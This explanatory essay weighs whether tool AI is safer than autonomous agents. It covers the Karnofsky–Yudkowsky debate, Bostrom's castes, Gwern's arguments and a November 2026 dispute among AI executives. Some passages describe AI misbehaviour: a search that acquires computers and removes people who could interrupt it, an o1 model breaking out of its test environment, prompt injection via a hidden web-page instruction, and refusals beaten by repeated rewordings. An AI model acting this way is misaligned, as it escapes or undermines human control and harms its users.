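# AI as an amplifier of human intent: whether tools are safer than autonomous systems, and how the industry uses the idea

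## What it means to call AI an amplifier

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), an amplifier is a system that increases what a person can achieve while the person supplies the goal. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a proof uses it as an amplifier, and so does a swindler who asks it to polish a fraudulent email. The main rival term is "agent", meaning a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. The choice of term implies a claim about safety. If AI only magnifies what people want, its dangers are the ones people already pose, which societies have long practice in handling. Some of the danger comes from the system itself if it chooses its own actions.

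A narrower term, tool AI, means AI that gives answers or does bounded work on request and leaves the choice of action to a person. A route planner is tool AI, while the software that drives a driverless taxi is an agent. Autonomy, which is how much a system decides and does without a person's direction or approval, is a matter of degree, so many products fall in between. People also distinguish augmentation, where AI works with a person on a task, from automation, where AI does the task for the person. This distinction is separate from the one between tools and agents, since a translation program can replace a human translator and still do only bounded work on request.

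### The idea before modern AI

The idea of AI as an amplifier is about as old as the field. W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) compares amplifying intelligence to amplifying physical power with a steam engine. A workman of his day had a thousand horsepower available and supplied about a tenth of one horsepower from his own muscles. Ashby estimated that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would let a person bring an IQ of a million to a problem.

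Ashby argued that a machine could amplify intelligence, just as machines already amplify muscle power. To the objection that a machine can only do what its designer put into it, he replied that a medieval engineer would have said the same about muscle power. Yet a stoker uses a little energy to shovel coal into a furnace, and the coal then releases much more. Ashby wanted the same two stages for intelligence, which he took to be selection. Producing candidate answers is easy (a kaleidoscope can do it), and the skill lies in picking the right one. Suppose he wants a plumber and knows two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection between two options, or one bit. That choice then leads his secretary to make a selection of 15.6 bits, when she finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory.

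In Ashby's larger example, a person specifies a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. A machine coupled to the economy then rejects one state of affairs after another until it reaches one that meets these conditions, "without further reference to the designer". Today that machine would be called an agent with a remarkably ambitious task, since the person supplies the goal and the machine does everything else. Ashby did suggest running the search in a model of the economy instead of the economy itself, which would have made the machine much more like tool AI, but his reason was to save time. So calling a machine an "amplifier" in this early sense did not mean that a person would choose its actions, or even see them in advance.

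In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported tracking his own working hours and finding that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time preparing to think, by finding papers, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He thought computers could take over that preparation, while people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results.

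Licklider placed symbiosis between two other arrangements. In "mechanically extended man", the operator supplies all the direction and the machine serves as a better arm or eye. In automation, the machine does the work, and the remaining people mostly handle what the engineers could not automate. Licklider did not expect symbiosis to last. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he conceded that machines would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. He estimated five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

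Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, supplied the word "augmentation". *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) set out a research programme for the US Air Force's Office of Scientific Research. Engelbart's 1963 version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, defines augmentation as raising a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their own needs and solve it. Success is measured by what the person can then understand and do, so a machine that gives a correct answer nobody can follow has achieved little, although it would have satisfied Ashby.

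### Toyama's multiplier

All three were writing about machines they hoped somebody would build, while Kentaro Toyama tried to explain why existing machines had disappointed. He wrote about the use of computers, phones and television to help poor communities. In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, Toyama (2011) argued that technology is "merely a tool that multiplies human capacity in the direction of human intent".

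On Toyama's view, technology multiplies what is already there. Skilled and well-meaning people get a lot from a computer, people without schooling get little, and a corrupt official gets better at corruption. On an additive view, a computer would give every village roughly the same boost. Toyama gave three mechanisms for the multiplying effect: richer people have more access to technology, they have more capacity to use it through education and connections, and people differ in what they want to do with it.

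Toyama's best-documented case is the telecentre, a room with internet-connected computers in a poor village. Supporters called for one in each of India's 640,000 villages, and one paper suggested that telecentres could double rural incomes. Telecentres had some successes, including a video call with an agricultural expert that saved a farmer's okra crop. But most could not cover running costs of a little over $100 a month, and many closed within months or years. The few that did well nearly always had a devoted non-profit or a talented entrepreneur behind them. This fits the theory, though a capable champion would help almost any project, and he described the research on telecentres as limited in rigour and scale.

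Toyama used guns to illustrate amplification. He agreed with the gun lobby that violence needs human intent first, and with its opponents that guns magnify hurtful intent that would otherwise have stayed weaker. Both points apply to AI. Even if every harm begins with a person, a more powerful tool in the same hands does more damage, so calling AI an amplifier does not mean the technology plays no part in the harm.

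Toyama's other claim, that technology cannot make up for missing capacity, looks shakier for AI. He asked readers to imagine a researcher and a very poor farmer, each with an internet-connected PC and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The researcher would easily raise more, because of education, contacts and confidence. If both also had an AI system that could write the appeal and plan the campaign, the researcher would probably still raise more, but the AI would supply some of the skill the farmer lacks. How much it would supply is an empirical question about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without one. Large uplift for beginners would be welcome in education, but it would also weaken an old safeguard, that many people with bad intentions aren't competent enough to act on them.

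Toyama ended by asking whether the idea of amplification itself might need adjusting. In his theory, the intent always comes from people and institutions that predate the technology, which is uncontroversial for telecentres.

### "Not a tool" and "not an agent"

Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, argues that AI is an agent and not a tool. He said so on the American television programme *The Daily Show* in 2025 and again at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, in a speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He said that a person decides whether a knife cuts salad or kills someone, whereas AI is a knife that can make that decision itself. He compared leaders who want AI to fight their wars to Vortigern, a British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries against the Picts and Scots, in a story Harari called part myth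 and part history. In the story, the mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it over.

Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, had already answered Harari's television remark in *AI is not an agent* (2025), which distinguished three ways of seeing AI: as a competitor, as a collaborator and as a tool. She said his remark treated AI as a competitor, and she defended seeing it as a tool. On her account, an agent acts with forethought and intention, and regulates and reflects on its own conduct. Present machines can't do that. Talk of machine agency also takes agency from people and, she suggested, really gives it to whoever designs and controls the machines.

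Margaryan and Harari disagree less than it appears, because she defines an agent by what kind of being it is, while he defines it by its ability to learn, change and make decisions. He told the Davos audience that AIs have no mind and that there is no evidence they feel anything. A program with no intentions in Margaryan's sense can still delete the wrong folder. Harari overreached when he said, without citing a study, that recent years had shown AI agents acquiring a will to survive, and his knife image leaves out the person who usually gave the system its task. Margaryan recommended that AI remain firmly under human control, but calling a system a tool does not put anyone in control of it. Her point about designers still holds, since a company that says its product "decided" something draws attention away from its own decisions.

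To measure agency, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) splits it into autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. It uses these properties to profile systems as different as the Go program AlphaGo, a Waymo driverless car and two chatbots, one with access to software tools. It also divides autonomy into levels, because rules without them would treat very different systems alike.

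Autonomy has more than one meaning. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, reports that several scholars use a definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook. Under this definition, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. A fixed chess program therefore has little autonomy, although it plays whole games without human help. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) instead treats autonomy as freedom from outside control, which includes generating both goals and the means to reach them.

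For judging safety, "tool or agent" comes down to four questions:

- Who set the goal?
- Who chose the steps?
- Who could stop the action before it did harm?
- Whose standards limited it?

The word "tool" sounds reassuring because the person holding a tool such as a kitchen knife mostly sets the goal, chooses the steps, can stop at any point, and decides what standard to apply. King Vortigern set the original goal for his mercenaries, but they chose the steps, and when it mattered nobody could stop them or hold them to any standard but their own. An AI system that writes and runs software on request falls between these cases. The user sets the goal, and the system picks most of the steps. The user can stop it in principle, if they are watching and understand what is on the screen.

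That proviso is serious because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. A person who approves everything has the power to stop a harmful action but is unlikely to use it. Refusal complicates the question about standards. Many AI systems decline some requests because of standards set by someone other than the user, usually the developer. A system that refuses is, to that extent, a worse amplifier of its user's intent, and often a safer one. If critics are right that useful tools tend to turn into agents, the answers can also change over a product's life. When a company's slogan is about amplifying people, the company has usually answered only the first of the four questions.

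### Three ways to come to harm

Harm can reach the world through these systems by three routes, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

Misuse is harm that a person intended and the AI helped cause. For example, a man asks a chatbot to write a message that sounds like it came from his aunt's bank. He sends it to her, and she transfers her savings. The person who intends the harm may not be the user. If a stranger hides an instruction in a web page, and somebody's AI assistant reads the page and forwards private files, the stranger has misused the assistant.

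A mistaken instruction causes harm when the system does what a person asked, but the person asked for the wrong thing or set the task up wrongly. For example, a shop owner might tell an assistant to delete all customer records older than two years, forgetting that the tax office requires them to be kept for six. Ashby's three conditions have the same weakness on a larger scale, because a country under permanent curfew, with compulsory labour at £501 a year per family, could satisfy all three.

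Departure from intent is harm caused by an action that neither the user nor the developer wanted. For example, a user asks an assistant to book a restaurant for Friday evening, and the assistant cancels a hospital appointment that clashes with the booking.

The last two can be hard to tell apart because every request leaves things out. A useful test is whether the person, shown the planned action beforehand, would have recognised it as what they had asked for. The shop owner would have, despite regretting it later, but the diner would not.

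AI researchers put much of their effort into intent alignment, which means getting a system to try to do what its user or operator (the business that deploys it) wants, whether or not that is good. Better intent alignment should make systems depart less often from what the user or operator wants. It may also catch some mistaken instructions, such as an order to delete tax records, if the system checks with the user first. It offers no protection against misuse by the user, and may make matters worse, because a user with harmful aims gets a more faithful assistant.

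### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows how the routes trade off. Suppose people use each of three systems 100 million times a year, and one use in 100,000 is hostile, or 1,000 hostile uses a year for each system. Suppose also that each successful hostile use costs $1 million, as does each departure from intent.

| Invented system | Hostile uses not refused | Share that succeed | Harms from misuse | Departures from intent | Yearly cost |
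|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tool | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 1 | $11 million |
| Stronger tool that refuses nothing | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 1 | $51 million |
| Equally strong agent that refuses 90% of hostile requests | 100 | 5% | 5 | 20 | $25 million |

The cost in millions of dollars is H × (1 − r) × s + d, where H is the number of hostile uses, r is the share of them that the system refuses, s is the share of the rest that succeed, and d is the number of departures.

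The agent departs from intent twenty times as often as either tool and still costs half as much as the stronger one. It owes that entirely to refusal, which has no necessary connection with being an agent. Give the stronger tool the same 90 per cent refusal rate and its cost falls to $6 million, the lowest of all. The weak tool beats the agent mainly because it isn't much help to anyone hostile, and presumably it isn't much help to anyone else either. (The model counts no benefits.)

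The ranking also changes easily. If only one use in a million is hostile, the weak tool costs $2 million, the stronger tool $6 million and the agent $20.5 million, which makes the agent the worst of the three. Persistent attackers can also change the order. If there are again 1,000 hostile uses, but each hostile user tries up to ten wordings, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of getting past the refusal, about 65 per cent get through. The agent's cost then rises to roughly $53 million, slightly above that of the stronger tool. The formula doesn't include whether a system is a tool or an agent, so judging which is safer requires estimating the rates, which is much harder than labelling the systems.

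The formula also leaves out mistaken instructions. A term for them would probably grow with the number of steps a system takes before anyone checks the result. That would tend to count against agents, though a system that asks good questions before it starts could do better than a tool that never asks any.

Rare and very large harms are a worse omission, because an average can hide them. Suppose, with another invented figure, that one of the three systems has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $100 billion harm. That adds $100 million a year to its expected cost, more than the total of the table's last column, yet in 999 years out of 1,000 its accounts would look the same as they do now. Nobody might recover from a loss that large, in which case the average is also a poor guide. Licklider noticed a version of this problem in 1960. He wrote that the combined probability of very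 unlikely situations is "often much too large to neglect", and he assigned them to the human operator, who has to be present and paying attention when one occurs.

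## The 2012 proposal to build tool AI instead of agents

Licklider wanted people to set the goals and judge the results mainly because more thinking would get done that way. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed much the same division of labour for safety. His essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* criticised a small research organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The institute hoped to make AGI "Friendly" by giving it goals that would turn out well for humanity. Karnofsky's second objection, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute assumed an AGI would have goals and act on them.

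### A planner that only displays its plans

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. The user can follow that route, change the settings to get another, or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that the software has no goal that depends on the user following its route, and so no goal that deceiving the user would serve.

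Karnofsky described a tool AI as working in two steps. It calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. It then summarises the calculation for a person, including what A would probably cause along the way and which other actions scored well. An agent does the same calculation and then executes A. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating from executing in nearly all existing software, which would let them build a tool version. IBM's Watson, which had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily list its top answers with a score for each.

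The institute had already discussed AI that only answers questions, but pictured it as an agent locked in a box. Karnofsky's tool would not be an agent, so it would not need to be confined. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no motive to hide the mistake. Before giving goals to an agent, people could also ask the tool what an agent with those goals would do.

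He expected AGI to be a tool by default, because practically all software could run as a tool and software kept overtaking people at new tasks. He also suspected, without high confidence, that any intelligent system must list possible actions and score them before carrying one out. If so, a programmer could always make the system stop after the scoring.

Some people had told Karnofsky that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program was bound to be an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. Others said that a good planner needs data, and that collecting data is a kind of action. Karnofsky's tool would treat its data as fixed and, if more would help, explain what to collect and why, for people to review. Once they had seen that it worked as intended, they could let it skip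 some of those reviews, one subject area at a time. Another objection was that somebody would build an agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals. He thought anyone that reckless would ignore theories of Friendliness too, so the remedy was security against such people.

### What the planner has to contain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He conceded that a planner of this kind might be the best design but denied that it would remove the need to get goals right.

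A planner can't find the "best" plan without a criterion, and Karnofsky's definition includes one, the parameter P. The criterion is easy to choose for driving directions, since travel time is close to what most drivers care about, but much harder for "cure my disease." Karnofsky had sketched the program in pseudocode in a dialogue with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). It builds a scoring function from the user's request, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action that scores highest. Yudkowsky said the sketch left four parts unexplained: understanding what the user wants, predicting the world, finding good plans, and explaining them. An agent needs most of the same parts, so he thought the same specialists would have to build either machine.

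A planner for open-ended problems couldn't consider "every possible action." Even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and such a planner would need far more drastic shortcuts. Yudkowsky gave the example of Rubik's Cube, where anyone can check exactly what a sequence of moves does. It still took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. The resulting plan therefore depends partly on the criterion for ranking plans and partly on which plans the search finds easily.

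A person then has to judge the plan. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a tree of billions of move sequences, too many for a person to check. A planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no biologist could confirm by reasoning alone that the protein would fold as predicted. Yudkowsky's example leaves out that a laboratory could make the protein and test it, but many plans can't be tested before they are carried out.

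Designers might therefore score each plan partly on whether the user understands it. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how this might fail. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the planner tells him that he will soon die whatever he does. He understands the prediction, despairs and kills himself, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

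This objection applies only to a program that chooses its words by predicting how the user will react. Karnofsky, replying in the comments, proposed a fixed procedure for displaying plans without scoring. Yudkowsky answered that any plan has a huge number of effects, and something has to choose which ones to report. For example, a plan to free up computer storage might overwrite everyone's music collection. A program that doesn't represent music as valuable has no basis for mentioning the loss, and one that reports every effect produces a summary too long for anyone to finish.

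Karnofsky thought ordinary software had solved this problem many times. He couldn't have followed a printout of Google Maps's calculations, yet the map showed him what he needed. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar contest to improve its film recommendations. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted anyone could easily say why it recommended a given film. Karnofsky suspected its builders had good ways of finding out. Neither had checked, though much of their disagreement depended on the answer.

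Yudkowsky also defended the institute against the charge that it had neglected tool AI. The idea had not been the obvious answer for John McCarthy or Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, and the leading textbook's three and a half pages on AI risk didn't mention it. This defense helps the institute's reputation more than its argument, since an idea can be good even if few people have proposed it. His examples of software that never asks permission are a stronger objection to the proposal. People tend to notice only the software that consults them, but a computer reallocates its memory without a pop-up, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

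### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the options into types he called castes. Katja Grace's reading group notes, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), summarise them.

| Type | What it does | When a person decides | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions and does nothing else | After each answer | Pocket calculator |
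| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for another | Before each command | Industrial robot |
| Sovereign | Pursues broad and possibly long-term aims by itself | When setting it up | Automated trading system |
| Tool | Runs without a design for pursuing goals | Before using the output | Google Maps |

The calculator is Bostrom's example, and the robot and the trading system come from a member of the reading group. The types overlap, since an oracle could be either a tool or an agent that can act only by answering questions. They also differ less in power than they seem to, because each could more or less do the work of the others. For example, an oracle that is constantly asked what to do next is close to being a sovereign.

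Bostrom thought it was less obvious than it looks which systems are safer. An oracle that works perfectly still gives great power to whoever asks the questions, so it offers no protection against misuse. A genie could describe what it was about to do and wait for approval. Grace pointed out that such a preview helps only in a narrow range of cases. The genie has to recognise that some feature of the outcome might bother its user, or it won't mention it. It also has to be unsure whether the user would object, because if it knew they would, it would presumably have chosen another plan.

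Bostrom was also sceptical that a powerful tool would stay passive. In passages quoted in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he imagines a programmer who writes a formal test of success and has the software search for anything that passes. A strong search will find solutions nobody had in mind, and some may be terrible. This can happen even if the software has no desires. The permanent curfew that would have satisfied Ashby's conditions is one such solution, although a person who saw it on screen could still reject it.

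Bostrom also described a worse case, in which the software acts before it shows the user any results. Because a sophisticated search has to be managed, the software may first plan it, deciding where to look and how much computing to use. That plan might begin with acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who could interrupt. If the software carries out the plan, the user never gets to decide whether it should. Bostrom concluded that it would then be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers could see which criteria would determine its output.

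That conclusion depends on what the software can access. A route planner on a computer with no network connection can't acquire more computers, however inventive its search, and Karnofsky's fixed data set was meant to impose this kind of limit. But limits on access don't help if the user removes them on the tool's advice. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) observes that the most capable resource a tool's owner has is often the tool itself, so a tool asked for the most effective plan might correctly recommend that its owner put it in charge.

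### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argued that even if tools were safer, people would not keep using them. His commercial argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If one step takes a share h of the total time, speeding up the other steps can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. A person who accounts for half the delay in each trading decision therefore limits the firm to twice its present speed.

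The pressure to remove the person grows as the software improves. In an invented example, a program takes nine minutes to prepare an order and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time, which hardly seems worth the risk. If the program becomes a hundred times faster, it needs 5.4 seconds while the person still needs sixty, so removing the person makes the process about twelve times faster.

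Gwern added that advice is usually a substitute for the result people want. For example, a driver wants to be at the destination, preferably without driving. Gwern conceded that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the change.

YouTube provides some evidence. It replaced a system that predicted which video a viewer would watch next with one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations. The project's lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single-launch improvement in two years. The viewer still approved every step by choosing what to click, but the software now pursued an objective that depended on the viewer's behaviour. Gwern suspected that Google Maps had changed in the same way. Google presumably tests versions of it to increase use, drivers follow its directions, and the traffic they create affects the next set of directions. If he is right, Karnofsky's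 example of a tool was already part of a larger system that pursued Google's goal.

Human-computer chess is a good test of the commercial argument because for some years the human partner clearly helped. In "advanced chess", a person plays with a chess program at hand. By Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players below grandmaster level left most of the play to programs but still added a great deal of strength by choosing among the moves the programs suggested. Around 2007 this began to reverse. Human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games because the opponent's program could exploit them. People now contribute mostly before the game, by preparing openings.

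Chess supports Gwern's conclusion, though not quite through Amdahl's law. He says human partners stopped helping because they made the moves worse, but he doesn't say they were too slow. Chess is also an unusually good case for dropping the person, since everybody agrees on what counts as winning and a human partner can add only skill. Someone who approves a company's payments may add no skill and still notice a payment the company never meant to make. Karnofsky's proposal needs people who can recognise a bad plan, which is easier than improving a good one. But it can still be hard. A chess player who can't see why one move is strong will often miss why another is a blunder.

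### Learning by acting

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its actions can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. It needs roughly a thousand results to get within a degree if the temperatures are random, but only about ten if it picks each temperature itself, because it can halve the remaining range every time. For simple problems like this, the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to log(1/ε). Gwern presents this as a result for a toy problem, and messier tasks may gain much less.

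Gwern found the same advantage throughout machine learning. Neural networks, the layered programs behind most modern AI, do better when they can choose which parts of an image to examine, how long to keep computing, or which examples to train on. AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions absent from the human games in its data. Gwern also offered what he called a trivial proof that an agent can do anything a tool can do and sometimes more, because it can always decline to act. He acknowledged that this assumes the agent has learned when to decline.

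Most of these choices are not the kind of action that worried Karnofsky. A network that looks twice at the corner of a photograph does not affect the outside world. AlphaGo learned by acting inside a game, but a Go player could ask it for a move and then play a different one. The argument is therefore a good case for agent-like training but a weaker one for products that act. It also doesn't address safety, since the extra things an agent can do include harmful ones.

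*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that as developers train AI systems to be more effective, the systems tend to behave more like agents. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. A model can do that only if somebody has let it run commands, so the example shows unexpected initiative in a system that could already act. It doesn't show that a program limited to displaying answers can get around that limit.

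### A world of bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed that a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, could provide the benefits of very capable AI without a single system that does everything. One service might translate documents, another design circuits and a third test the designs. Other services would do the research and programming needed to create new ones, so improvement wouldn't require a single machine that rewrites itself. Gwern describes this as a forecast that narrow tools will outcompete agents economically despite the advantages of agents.

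Five years earlier, Bostrom had objected that a modern economy contains too many tasks for anyone to write a special program for each, and that some of the tasks would change before the programs were ready. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would be worth much more. Drexler's services for building services answer part of this objection, since people would no longer have to write every program. But general-purpose language models count against the forecast as Gwern states it, because the same model can translate a contract and write a computer program.

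A person or another program also has to pass the output of one service to the next. If a person does it, Amdahl's law applies again. If a program does it, the collection becomes an agent made of bounded parts. This arrangement would still have some benefit, because engineers could inspect or block each handover, which is harder to do inside one large network.

Drexler did not expect agents to disappear. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a short forum comment, quotes him as saying he took it for granted that concerns about agents were important. The commenter thought that anyone who could build safe, obedient systems out of tools could probably build dangerous agents by the same methods. The commenter did not count this as a reason to give up on tools, because almost any successful research on controlling AI carries the same risk.

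### Which premises held up

Karnofsky was broadly right about the order of events. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, fits Bostrom's definition of an oracle (Quillette, 2024). A year later OpenAI released custom versions that people could link to actions, which makes them genies in Bostrom's terms. So a widely used general system answered questions before it did much else. Its developers also didn't have to write down a formula for its goals, which counts against the assumption that general ability needs a built-in goal.

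Language models did not bring the transparency Karnofsky promised. He pictured a list of options and scores that a person could read. A language model computes its answers from billions of numbers, and when a user asks it to explain an answer, it generates the explanation the same way. Yudkowsky was right about this, and right that extending a route planner wouldn't produce general ability. He seems less right about how hard it would be to get a machine to recognize what people care about. If a user asks a current language model about a plan that would erase everyone's music, it will probably mention that loss. This is encouraging for ordinary plans but weak evidence about plans too complicated for anyone to check.

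Gwern's commercial premise has held up best. Genie versions of a popular oracle followed only a year later, and If Anyone Builds It says the laboratories are building agents because users want them and it makes business sense. His argument about learning has a more mixed record. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gained much of its ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing its own data. Yet Gwern wrote that he had considered Bostrom's worry about agents arising inside tools mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents.

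The separation between calculating and executing also survived, but it makes agents as easy to build as tools. A developer can display a language model's text output to a person or send it to a program that runs it as a command, and switching between the two takes little work. Karnofsky had allowed for such a change in his exchange with Yudkowsky, where he described people examining the program's plans until they trusted them, "at which point more automation may be called for". He didn't say how much checking would be enough, and a company whose competitors have stopped checking will be tempted to check less.

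## How AI companies use the language of tools and amplifiers

By the autumn of 2026, the companies selling AI agents were also competing to promise that people would stay in charge of them. In November, the head of one company publicly accused his rivals of repeating slogans about tools while selling much the same products as he did.

### The dispute of November 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Adipec, an energy conference in Abu Dhabi, on 2 November that AI needs to be "a tool built for people" and that there "should not be a handoff to AI", according to The National. He said he could hardly believe that this set OpenAI apart from other AI companies, "but it does". In the same conversation, he said that 10,000 agents running an unreleased OpenAI model had worked together for about four days, with "no hierarchy", and solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous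 set of open questions in mathematics. The newspaper couldn't immediately verify the claim. If it is true, people may have set the goal, but it is hard to see how they could have chosen the steps.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". In the post, which TheWrap reported, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) if it were a thousand times smarter than they are. He called it lazy to treat such a system as inevitable and work only on making it safe. He believed in a future where everyone has more agency, but thought it would probably require the whole industry, including Meta, to leave its "default path", which is a bigger demand than Altman's.

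Three days later the news site Axios connected these remarks to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her sources were unnamed, and they described a "consensus" among "some employees", which could mean a large share of the company or only a few people. She also cited an old product slide, made public through litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

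Public statements by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were the better evidence. In a *New York Times* interview in February, he said people would "really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to the humans on them, and he described a possible economy in which AI systems would decide what to reward people for. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

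Amodei replied the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that Axios had conflated two questions. One is whether AI should govern, which he called "a terrible idea". The other is whether AI should do whole tasks by itself, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a piece of software. His view on that was mixed, and he doubted that other AI leaders thought differently. He wrote that some of them repeat that "AI should be just a tool" but do so "without actually doing anything different in their products".

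He answered his old remark about autonomous weapons by pointing out that Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for them. He didn't answer his remarks about safety-critical decisions or about AI systems giving orders.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei against the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Suleyman disagrees with Anthropic on other matters. Two months earlier, he had warned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*).

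### What they disagree about

Nobody in this dispute defended government by AI, but the two sides differ on how people might lose control. Amodei wrote as if someone would have to decide to give up control. Altman and Wang have a better case if people can lose it without anyone deciding to.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made that case in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that he presented as his own view. He imagined a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital. If it beats human-run competitors that also use AI, then human involvement only slows the business down, and its owners have a strong reason to give up control to the AI. If this happens across the economy, people lose their primacy in commerce without anyone having voted for it. This is Gwern's commercial argument applied to every firm at once. It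 also poses a problem for the idea of AI as an amplifier, because in Ball's example people who use AI to amplify their own work lose to a company run by AI.

If he is right, people need to object early, while the systems still depend on them. This makes it easier to understand Altman's remark, reported by AFP, that losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" would be "a terrible sales pitch" for a cancer cure. Many people would take the cure and worry about their voice later, when they might have little of it left.

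The people at Anthropic whom Mills described also have a serious argument, and their usual example is the driverless car. If such cars kill half as many people per mile as human drivers do, insisting on human drivers means accepting twice as many deaths. The same argument would apply to medicine and disaster prevention once an AI system had demonstrably done better than people. An executive who says that people must always be in control should be able to say how many additional deaths they would accept to keep that control.

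With his distinction, Amodei meant to accept this argument for cars but reject it for governments. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it leads to faster and better decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but said that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that the same applies to rule by AI.

This distinction works well for a parliament and a taxi, but less well for the cases in between. A hospital might let software decide which patient gets the next intensive-care bed. That is a specific task, and the software may do it better than a tired doctor, but if every hospital buys the same software, one company's product is rationing a public service. Amodei's "life-critical" decisions and his sketch of AI systems distributing resources also fall in between. Castro (2026) observed in *Anthropic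 CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds it increasingly difficult to keep the two questions apart.

Obsolete's newsletter post *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes a harsher criticism from outside the companies. It argues that all these executives share one project, replacing people with machines, and that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such machines at all. The post also quotes Amodei from a February podcast, where he suggested that representative governments might have a say in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic trains into its models. He said he wouldn't do it today "because the legislative process is so slow", which is hard to reconcile with his later statement that legitimacy should never give way to efficiency. He was talking about a company document, not about running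 a country, but that document will matter a great deal if the AI systems it shapes come to make many decisions.

### Where the language came from

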